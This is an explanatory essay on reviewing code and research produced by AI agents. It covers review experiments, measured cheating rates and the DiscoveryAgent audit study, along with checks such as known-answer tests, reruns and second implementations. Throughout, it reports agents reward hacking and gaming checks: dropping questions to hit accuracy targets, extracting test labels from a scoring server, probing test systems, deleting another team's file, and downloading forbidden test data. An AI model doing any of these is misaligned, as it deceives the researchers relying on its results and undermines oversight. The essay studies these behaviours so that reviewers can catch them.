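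Experiments on code review have mostly tested whether a label saying that AI wrote the code changes people's opinion of it, not how well they catch its defects. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The experimenters randomly varied whether each piece appeared to come from a junior or a senior author, and whether that author appeared to have used AI. The AI label did not affect the engineers' opinions of the code's effectiveness or its author's competence, but the author's seniority affected both. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which the label counted against the code. In one, at a large technology company, the whole effect came from people who had not adopted AI tools.

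The eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some participants saw passages with a header attributing them to an invented AI tool, while others saw the same passages without it. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled passages but gave them the same scrutiny.

These results give no sign that people review less carefully when they know AI wrote the code, and a few suggest that they become more suspicious. But labelling code as AI-written doesn't reproduce other features of agents' work, such as its volume, the confident report that comes with it and the tests it has already passed. The experiments also didn't measure how often reviewers caught known defects in agent-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that there is limited evidence on how approval decisions differ between human-written and AI-written changes,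 and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in reviewing AI-written changes. For now, it is reasonable to infer from other fields that automation bias affects code review, but the size of the effect is unknown.

GitHub records who reviews code, which may matter more than the reviewers' attitude. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests received a recorded review.

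| Who reviewed it | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Both people and AI reviewers | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Only people | 8.1% | 25.2% |

These percentages cover only the pull requests that had a review. Across all the agents' pull requests, a person left a visible review on about 30%. Maintainers may read code without commenting, so the share that somebody read may be higher. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, compared with fewer than 2% on people's work. A researcher who hears that an agent's code "passed review" should therefore ask whether a person reviewed it.

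Merge speed is harder to interpret. In Milanese and colleagues' data, half of the agent-supported changes were merged within 36 minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for human changes. The faster merges may reflect careless review, but there was time for a proper one, since 93 lines take about 19 minutes to read at 300 lines an hour. Most of the repositories were small, with a median of three authors, and a developer who directs an agent may have read the code before opening the pull request.

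### Shortcuts

An agent makes a mistake when it tries to do the task and gets something wrong. It takes a shortcut when it satisfies the check without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking or cheating. Both can produce the same code. For example, an agent told to reach at least 70% accuracy may measure 45%, remove the unanswered questions from the calculation, get 75% and stop. A careless author might have removed them with the same line of code.

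Mistakes can push a result up or down, and researchers tend to investigate disappointing numbers, so they catch some of them. When an agent takes a shortcut to satisfy a check, the result moves towards whatever the check rewards, so the check can't expose the shortcut. Older experiments on code review included nothing comparable, because their programmers had no reason to deceive a test and the experimenters chose which defects to seed.

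Agents often take shortcuts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of what models can do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. When models weren't warned against cheating, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The average model passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly.

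Instructions affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. Of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. Shortcuts in experiments by agents that share their work are therefore unlikely to be independent, and a reader who finds one should look for it in the other experiments.

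Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

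To see what these rates imply for a reviewer, let r be the share of experiments that contain one shortcut that changes the result. In the invented experiment, the average number of result-changing defects rises from 2 to 2 + r. That is about 2.01 at the lowest of Gray Swan's rates and 2.63 at the highest, so the expected number hardly moves. If the reader catches each of these defects with probability p, then

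chance that at least one survives = 1 − p² × (1 − r × (1 − p))

The table uses a detection rate of 50%. Its last column assumes the agent makes no mistakes that change the result, so only the shortcut can spoil it.

| Model | Cheating rate (r) | At least one survives, with 2 mistakes | Shortcut survives, with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 76% | 2% |
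| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 76% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 77% | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 81% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 83% | 31% |

When an agent still leaves two mistakes that matter, differences in how often models cheat barely change the reader's overall risk. As mistakes become rarer, cheating accounts for more of the remaining risk, and the gap between the best and worst models becomes very large.

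The rates are only a rough guide for research. Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to measure cheating, and an ordinary experiment may offer fewer opportunities for it. Some of what it counts, such as the deleted file, would not change a reported number. The estimates are also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, a reader probably catches shortcuts less than half the time, because the check that would normally raise suspicion has given a good result.

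### What better agents make easier

Better models should make fewer mistakes, so fewer defects should get past the reader. A reader who catches 50% of defects has a 75% chance of missing at least one result-changing defect if the code contains two, and a 50% chance if it contains one. To reduce the chance to 50% with two defects, the reader would have to catch 71% of defects, well above the average for professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment. The gain disappears if the researcher responds by asking for twice as many experiments, because the expected number of surviving defects is then the same as before.

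The extent of the improvement is uncertain because most of the comparisons above used models from 2025 or earlier. Improta and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and scanners found defects in about two thirds of its answers. They deliberately chose tasks that tend to produce defects, so this figure can't be used to estimate the model's usual defect rate.

An agent can also do work that a busy colleague would resent, such as dividing a finished experiment into parts that a person can read in one sitting, and dividing it again if the first division is awkward. The rearranged code should produce the same numbers as before on the same data and seeds, so the researcher can check whether the division introduced a defect. The agent can also stop for inspection at agreed points, which 11 of the 21 users in the *Hedwig* survey preferred.

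An agent's explanations of its code help if the reader can check them. If the reader asks "Is the accuracy calculated correctly?", the agent may just reassure them. If they ask "Which line sets the number that the accuracy is divided by, and what is its value in this run?", they can confirm the answer in a minute. The researcher can also write down, before the agent starts, which questions the accuracy must cover, how long the baseline should train and how many seeds the report should average. A reader can then find otherwise silent errors in these choices by comparing the code with what the researcher wrote.

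Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. Some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system, so a reader who looks only for the shortcuts named in the instructions may miss their replacements.

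## Tests of people checking AI-run research

Researchers have rarely tested how many known errors people catch in agent-run research. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The paper describes a system of the same name, built mainly at Stanford University, that works through a research project one hypothesis at a time and stores every query, result and version of the code. A separate AI reviewer, called an audit agent, can search those records and answer a scientist's questions about them. The study asked whether people catch more errors with the audit agent than without it.

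### One hour with a paper that contains 36 errors

The team took an unfinished project in which DiscoveryAgent was learning to predict how mutations change the way a protein works, and had audit agents write it up in the style of an academic paper. Language models then proposed three sets of 25 ways to misrepresent the work and rated each of the 75 as easy, medium or hard to find. The team dropped the easy ones, duplicates, and errors that hardly anyone could find in the time available, such as a small change to a number that stayed within its error bars. A language model wrote the remaining 36 errors into the paper.

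The team randomly split eight people into two groups of four and gave everyone the same paper and code. Participants timed themselves and had one hour to identify errors as they would in a conference review, recording where each error was and why it was wrong. One group could search the code for keywords but could not use any AI tools. The other group also had DiscoveryAgent's stored records and the AI reviewer, which could read everything but could not change or rerun anything.

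| | Paper and code only | With the records and the AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate, out of 36 | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Queen and colleagues summarise the improvement with the AI reviewer in two ways. Their introduction gives a ratio of nine, which compares the shares of findings that matched an inserted error (42.4% ÷ 4.8%). Their abstract gives "14x", which compares the average number of inserted errors each person found (3.50 ÷ 0.25). Both ratios are correct, but neither measures how many errors people missed. Even with the AI reviewer, participants missed an average of more than 32 of the 36 inserted errors.

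### How much the fourteenfold difference can bear

An average of 0.25 errors across four people means that the group found one error in total, so the ratio of 14 depends on a single finding. A second error would have cut the ratio to 7, and with no errors the ratio would have been undefined.

With groups this small, the random assignment of people could also have affected the result. There are 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, and two of them put the four best error-finders together. So even the clearest possible result, with everyone in one group outscoring everyone in the other, would happen by chance once in 35 tries. The gap of 14 errors to 1 is wide enough that the extra help probably did make a difference, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

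It is also unclear which part of the help mattered. The assisted group had both the stored records and the AI reviewer, and participants may have needed the records to catch some of the inserted errors. The study had no group with the records but no AI, and no group with an ordinary coding assistant, which most researchers would use by default.

The people who built DiscoveryAgent also chose the errors, designed the interface and ran the test. Language models invented the errors, and an AI reviewer might be unusually good at spotting the kind of change another language model would make. An AI model also scored the test by matching each finding to the list of 36 errors, without being told which group the finding came from. The team repeated the matching five times, got the same result for 53 of the 54 findings, and then settled two doubtful ones by hand. The scoring was therefore consistent,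 but one wrong match in the unassisted group would have doubled its score or cut it to zero.

The other 20 findings in that group weren't necessarily mistakes. The list contained only the inserted errors, so a participant who reported a real fault in the agent's own work earned nothing for it. The agent's work could have had such faults. At another stage of the same project, an AI reviewer found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the held-out test data, which its instructions forbade.

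The two groups' sessions suggest how a person and an AI reviewer can correct each other. When the AI reviewer flagged a statistical inconsistency, one participant doubted it and pointed to a figure in the paper. The AI reviewer then distinguished the two quantities involved and withdrew the claim. Another participant asked the AI reviewer to check the methods, and it found that the paper and the code disagreed about numerical precision.

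### Why the rates are so far below the older ones

Professional programmers found about half of the faults in Basili and Selby's experiment, while the people who had only the paper and the code found less than 1%. The two tasks have little in common except that both involve code.

| | Basili and Selby's professionals | Unassisted group in the DiscoveryAgent study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32 | 4 |
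| Material | Programs of 147 to 365 lines, with a specification | A research paper and the code behind it |
| Place of the errors | In the code | In the paper |
| Number of errors | 7 to 12 per program | 36 |
| Time | About 2.75 hours per program | Up to 1 hour |
| Preparation | Four-hour tutorial on the techniques | Instructions to review as for a conference |
| Share found | 50% | 0.7% |

When applying this result to code review, it matters most that Queen and colleagues put the errors in the paper and left the code unchanged. Someone who read every line of code for bugs would have found none of the 36 errors. To catch one, a participant had to pick the right sentence in the paper, find the code or output behind it, and notice that the two disagreed. In the older experiments, the specification was correct and the errors were in the program, which was short enough to read in full.

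Participants also had much less time per error than Basili and Selby's professionals, with 100 seconds (one hour for 36 errors) compared with 14 to 24 minutes. Unassisted participants averaged 5.25 reported findings each, so their detection rate would have been about 15% even if every finding had been a different inserted error.

Removing the easy errors lowered the detection rate further. If the paper had also contained 14 easy errors and each unassisted participant had caught half of them, the group's detection rate would have been 14.5% instead of 0.7%, with no change in anyone's skill.

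The conference framing probably drew attention away from the code as well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks its reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. One scientist thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviewers did better only at checking the code. This is a single comment, but it fits Braz and colleagues' finding that almost nobody noticed the logged password until the instructions mentioned security.

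Both detection rates describe a different task, so neither should be used to predict how a person would do on the invented 1,200-line experiment. With either rate, the formula for two result-changing defects would give a chance of about 99% or more that at least one survives. The study does show that an hour of open-ended reading is a poor way to check whether a report matches its code. A reader with one hour would do better to choose the two or three claims that matter most, such as the headline accuracy, and trace each back to the lines and output that produced it.

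### Larger tests with smaller pieces of work

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judge assertions written by an LLM. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition doesn't hold at that point. For example, an assertion that the number of scored answers equals 200 would stop the invented accuracy code as soon as it dropped the unanswered questions. Agents can write many assertions, but a person still has to decide whether each one states the right condition.

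The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions and 20 are incorrect. At these rates, a programmer would accept about 59 correct assertions and 10 incorrect ones, and reject 21 correct ones. Incorrect assertions would make up 15% of those accepted, down only from 20% of those written. Length can't explain this result, since an assertion is usually a single line. To judge one, a programmer has to know what the surrounding code should do, and a reviewer needs the same knowledge to spot a weak baseline or a wrong subset of the data.

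Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. People who checked the usual list of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is a good reason to repeat the DiscoveryAgent study with more people before relying on its result.

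*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person noticed 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialised agents made. These shares come from a record of corrections, so they would be lower if they included errors that nobody noticed. The errors the person noticed included fitted crystal orientations with no valid peak behind them, and an anomalous-looking orientation value that an agent then traced to a wrong frame of reference. The agents mostly diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person judged whether the output made physical sense.

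That kind of judgment works only when the error produces a strange result. A person who knows the physics can see that a fit without a peak is meaningless, but a wrong accuracy figure that looks plausible has no visible sign of error.

### High scores that did not solve the problem

In the tests so far, people looked for errors in a report, an assertion or a set of steps. In two larger projects, agents did research for days, and the code itself mostly worked.

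Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model supplies the labels from which a stronger model learns. It serves as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

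where the ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents never saw the test labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high, as the best result from ten random seeds would be.

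Some agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher, which none of the researchers had predicted.

| What an agent did | What someone reading the code could see |
|---|---|
| On maths problems, chose the most common answer because it was usually right | A method that never uses the weak teacher |
| On coding problems, ran the solutions and read off which ones worked | Code that executes the solutions it should be judging |
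| Trained with many random seeds, kept the best model and built on it | A loop that selects by score, if the selection is in the code |
| Worked out some test labels from the scoring server's replies | Little in the final method, since the pattern is in the series of submissions |

The researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They give few details of how they noticed, but they could not have done so from the scores alone, because a gamed score looks like a good one. Someone had to check how a method reached its score and whether it still solved the original problem. When the team patched the set-up, the agents found new ways around it.

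A line-by-line review could have caught the first two shortcuts if the reviewer knew the point was to learn from the weak teacher. A reviewer who looked only for bugs would have approved them, because the code ran correctly and did what the agent intended. A reviewer could have seen the seed selection in some cases, but would have needed the server's log to detect the label extraction.

Even without any gaming, a line-by-line review wouldn't have shown whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere, because a method can be coded correctly and still fail on a new dataset. The only way to find out was to run them, so the team applied two of the best ideas from the chat task to new datasets. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second recovered 0.75 in maths but made results worse in coding. When the team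 tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

In maths and coding, the agents' shortcuts also worked on test questions that Wen and colleagues had deliberately drawn from harder or different sources. The researchers therefore recommend trying an agent's ideas on entirely separate datasets. They also say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have.

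In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents produced 1,601 training methods, too many for people to check each one by rerunning it. AI monitors read the code before each run and the transcripts afterwards, and found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent reran the same model to try for a higher score by luck, which shows up in the record of runs but not in the code.

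The 2.4% leaves out any cheating that the monitors missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

### Working code and a rejected paper

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two research teams whose papers were not yet public, gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the lead researcher on each paper to grade the result as a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors.

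One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Both agents completed the engineering on their own, except for one software bug that the team had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

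The reviewers' main objections concerned the research design and the conclusions:

- The personality agent chose its five traits by hand. It trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of it. The reviewer called this measure potentially circular, since the training may raise the count almost automatically.
- The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "proof by example".

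A line-by-line review would have missed both problems, because the word-counting code could count perfectly and the signals could have failed exactly as reported. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and all the code the agents had committed, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. One script reproduced every result. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught each one before it reached the final draft. Someone checking only whether the numbers came from the code would have had good reason to approve both papers.

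Reading the code could still have settled some of the reviewers' questions. The alarm paper described one test in its main text and another in its appendix, and the reviewer could not tell which had produced an important table, but the code would have shown it. The agent had also rewritten a competing method although the original code was public, and the reviewer asked for a comparison of the two versions. A reader could have checked the code for differences, since a faulty rewrite would have made the baseline weaker than it should have been, which is one of the five silent errors.

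Ding and colleagues argue that polished papers can hide failures visible only in the code and in the records of an agent's work, so they want reviewers to verify the whole research process. In the shadow evaluations, the worst faults were visible in the papers themselves, at least to someone who had spent months on the same question. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted also noticed many of these faults, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether these AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

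Kirgis and colleagues write that they studied only two papers because in-depth grading takes days of an expert's time. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team's leading members are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which the team lists as a possible bias. When the team repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. The team plans to test newer models, which may choose better designs.

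The invented experiment could have the same kind of fault. Suppose the agent had written the 200 test questions itself and made most of them easy. A reviewer could confirm that all 1,200 lines of code are correct, reproduce the reported accuracy exactly, and still know very little about how good the model is.

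## Checks that do not depend on a person reading every line

Reading is a slow way to find out whether a program does what its author intended. A reviewer can instead run the program on a case with a known result, recalculate the reported number, or use software that looks for particular faults. Some of these checks expose silent errors that careful readers tend to miss. Most take little human time, and it makes sense to do those before reading any code, since a failed check means the code will change and someone will have to read it again.

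### Cases with a known answer

A known-answer test runs the code on a case whose correct result the checker worked out beforehand. For the accuracy code in the invented experiment, ten made-up results are enough, with four right, two wrong and four unanswered. Accuracy over all ten is 40%. The fragment that drops unanswered questions divides 4 by 6 and prints 67%, so the checker knows something is wrong without finding the faulty line.

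All five silent errors have a test of this kind. The figures below are invented.

| Silent error | Test | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data leaks through scaling | Change one test row from 50 to 1,050 and look at the scaled training data | No change | A training value moves from 1.00 to 0.70 |
| The metric covers the wrong subset | Score the ten made-up results | 40% | 67% |
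| The baseline is too weak | Train the old method on data for which its authors published a score of 68% | About 68% | 55% |
| A setting never takes effect | Set the learning rate to 0 | The model learns nothing | The model learns as usual |
| The report gives only the best seed | Enter the old method as if it were the new one | A gain of about 0 | A gain of about 1.5 points |

The scaling test works because the test set should not influence the training data. Suppose the 10,000 rows have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a training value of 60 scales to 1.00. One extreme test row raises the overall mean to 50.1 and the standard deviation to 14.1, so the leaky fragment scales the same training value to 0.70.

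The seed test needs repeating because even a fair comparison of the old method with itself will show a gain half the time. If the code keeps the best of ten runs and compares it with a single further run, it will show a gain 10 times out of 11. Five gains in five attempts would happen 62% of the time with the biased code and 3% of the time with fair code.

The seed test is also a negative control, a run that should show no effect. The best-known negative control in machine learning is to shuffle the labels, so that the inputs carry no information about them, and rerun the whole experiment. With two equally common classes and 2,000 test rows, a sound experiment should then score about 50%, and between 47.8% and 52.2% in 95 runs out of 100. A score of 58% means that the labels are leaking to the model. With only 200 test rows, the range widens to 43% to 57%, which is enough to hide a substantial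 leak.

The checker has to shuffle the labels before any other step. Suppose a program uses all the rows to pick the 20 input columns that best match the labels, and only then splits the data. If the checker shuffles first, the program will find 20 columns that match the shuffled labels by luck, in the test rows too, and the score will be above 50%. If the checker shuffles after the program has picked the columns, the columns will no longer match the labels, and the check will miss the leak.

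Shuffling the labels doesn't expose the error in the scaling fragment, because that code never uses the labels. It also misses scans of the same patient on both sides of the split, unless the checker gives all of a patient's scans the same random label. If each scan gets its own random label, recognising the patient doesn't help the model guess the label.

An agent can write the code for all these tests, but a person should choose the cases and work out the answers, which might take an hour. An agent that defines accuracy as accuracy on answered questions will write a test that expects 67%, and the faulty code will pass. For the baseline test, somebody also has to compare the result with a published score, which many of the agents in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues failed to do.

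Agents can suggest tests that nobody thought of. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that works out general properties a piece of code should have and then searches for inputs that break them. For example, accuracy shouldn't change when the questions are in a different order. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, libraries that much research code relies on. But the team had to check the results extensively by hand before reporting the bugs, because a broken property can also mean that the agent guessed the wrong property.

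### Running the experiment again and recounting

A rerun starts from the raw data in a fresh copy of the software environment, uses the same seeds, and compares the new numbers with the reported ones. It exposes numbers that came from an older version of the code, came from leftover files or were typed in by hand. *Glite ARF* (Philippov, Katunin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a project in which up to twelve agents worked in parallel to predict how hard English words are for learners. An agent adding 2,244 test rows to some files also recomputed the existing data and corrupted 20,304 training rows. A rerun from the raw data would not have reproduced numbers that depended on those files. In the same project, a list that agents kept by hand showed 75 of 64 tasks as complete.

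Reruns now take very little human time. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate on this benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Small differences between runs are normal, since some operations on graphics processors don't give exactly the same result twice.

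However, a rerun with the same seeds will reproduce all five silent errors. Rerunning with new seeds exposes one of them, which is reporting the best of several runs. If the standard deviation between runs is one point and the agent reported the best of ten runs at 71.5%, ten new runs will average about 70%, and that average is rarely off by more than 0.6 points. This check works even when the agent chose the best run by hand and left no trace in the code. It takes ten training runs but almost no human time.

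Recomputing the headline number is the quickest way to catch a metric that covers the wrong subset. The agent saves one row per question, with the model's raw answer and the correct one, and the checker counts the matches. In the earlier invented example, the model's answer would be correct in 90 of the 200 rows, so the accuracy is 45%, even if the report has a different figure. The checker should use the raw answers, not a column that already marks them right or wrong, because the marking code may be faulty too.

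Reading a random sample of the rows helps catch marking defects. A defect that shifts accuracy by five points must affect at least 5% of the questions, so a random sample of 60 has at least a 95% chance of including an affected question. Marking 60 short answers by hand takes perhaps half an hour, although long answers take more time and expertise.

Neither check shows whether the experiment behind a score was sound. A leak or an undertrained baseline changes the model itself, so its saved answers will still add up to the reported score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that produced papers in which a single script could reproduce every number, and the reviewers still rejected them.

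### Rules that software can check

Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, studied 1,323 issues that reviewers had raised in 493 pull requests. They rewrote each issue as a broken rule, worked out what type of tool could check that rule, and concluded that static analysis tools could in principle catch 76% of the issues.

The 76% is an upper bound, since Mehrpour and LaToza ran no tools and counted rules that no current tool can check. They cite one study in which the analyser PMD could find 16% of the defects that reviewers had found, and another in which three analysers together found 4.5% of 594 real bugs. They also define defects broadly. Style checkers account for 25 of the 76 percentage points, and a style checker won't find an incorrect accuracy figure. Another 25 points come from tools that search for specific code patterns, which are more useful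 for experiments. Such a tool can find statistics computed before a split, the kind of mistake Samsonau's scanner looks for, as well as an option that no later line uses or a call to `max` over repeated runs.

General rules don't catch the wrong subset or the weak baseline, but rules written for one project can. In the PMD study, project-specific rules would have made another 17% of the defects detectable. If a researcher writes down that every model gets 50 epochs and that accuracy is always measured on 200 questions, a script can check in a second what would otherwise require judgement. Writing these rules takes a few minutes and is best done before the agent starts.

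Philippov and colleagues built their framework on project rules. They first put the rules in the agents' instructions, but the agents broke them a few per cent of the time, which added up to dozens of broken files over several weeks. Now fixed Python scripts check each file an agent produces, and work can't continue until the file passes. In one project, the framework's scripts made up about a quarter of the 17,915 logged commands but took only about 1% of the running time. That figure doesn't include the hours people spent writing the scripts.

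In the project on the difficulty of English words, such scripts missed four sets of input features that contained the answer. One set came from a language model whose prompt included the true difficulty score, labelled "actual difficulty". A combined model had a typical prediction error (RMSE) of 0.609, which looked suspiciously low. Without the four sets, the error was 0.802. All the files had passed the scripts' checks, so a person had to decide that these features were leaks. Because the scripts had forced the agents to record which code produced each score, the team then found the cause within minutes.

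The team was lucky that the leak was so large, because an error of 0.79 would have looked like ordinary progress. Shuffling the difficulty scores before the agents built any features would have exposed the leak without relying on anybody's suspicion, because the features would have predicted the shuffled scores too. Building the features again would have cost little in this case, since one of the four sets had used $14.52 in model calls.

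Philippov and colleagues say that their scripts don't catch a wrong analysis or a wrong baseline, and that an agent told to get around a rule could rewrite the script that checks it. Since some agents also take shortcuts without being told to, the scripts should be kept where the agent can't edit them. How often the scripts catch a defect is unknown, but the team plans to measure this by reproducing its own past incidents in test projects.

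### A second implementation

If another programmer writes the same experiment from the same description and gets a different result, at least one of the two programs is wrong, and nobody has to read either one to find that out. If the results agree, both programs could still contain the same fault, so the checker needs to know how likely that is.

In the 1980s, engineers proposed running several versions of a program in aircraft and railway control and trusting the majority. They assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it. Each program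 had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. But when one failed, others often failed on the same input. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests.

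| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if the programs failed independently | About 126 | About 115 |

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved more than one program. A second program would still reveal more than half of the faults, because a fault shared by some programs can be absent from most of the others. For example, four students made the same mistake when comparing angles. If one of their programs were compared with another chosen at random from the other 26, the second would have the same mistake 12% of the time. Ron and colleagues found that redundancy helps even though failures overlap. When they let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures in a million fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups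 never failed.

The shared faults came from shared misunderstandings. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification. Ron and colleagues traced many of the agents' shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification.

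Requests for experiments are usually much vaguer than that specification. If a researcher asks two agents to "measure accuracy", both may drop the unanswered questions, and their agreement on 75% will look like confirmation. If the researcher states which questions count, a second implementation should expose the wrong subset, the dead setting and often the undertrained baseline. It is unlikely to expose the scaling leak, which may change the result by a few tenths of a point, no more than a new seed would. Both agents may also scale the data before splitting it because they learned from the same published code.

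Knight and Leveson's students averaged about 48 hours each, and a person would need 20 hours to write the invented experiment again, which cancels the time saved. An agent can write the second version instead, so that a person only has to explain the differences. Usually only the parts where a mistake would do the most harm are worth duplicating, such as the 250 lines that measure accuracy. The checker should compare the two versions question by question, because both can give an overall accuracy of 71% while marking 30 questions differently.

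### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 1,200 lines every time they change. Anthropic now runs one on every proposed change to its own code. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that caused earlier claude.ai incidents.

Those bugs had already got past the engineers, so the figure is a rough estimate of how often an AI reviewer catches what people miss. If the AI reviewer misses the other two thirds and the human reader catches 50% of defects, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the two result-changing defects in the invented experiment survives both. With the reader alone, the chance is 75%. The estimate may not hold for silent errors, though, because somebody noticed the bugs behind these incidents. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

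In an experiment separate from their study of eight people, Queen and colleagues tested what an AI reviewer needs to catch false claims. They took 50 claims that DiscoveryAgent had made about its work on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the altered claims. It scored an F1 of 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the report.

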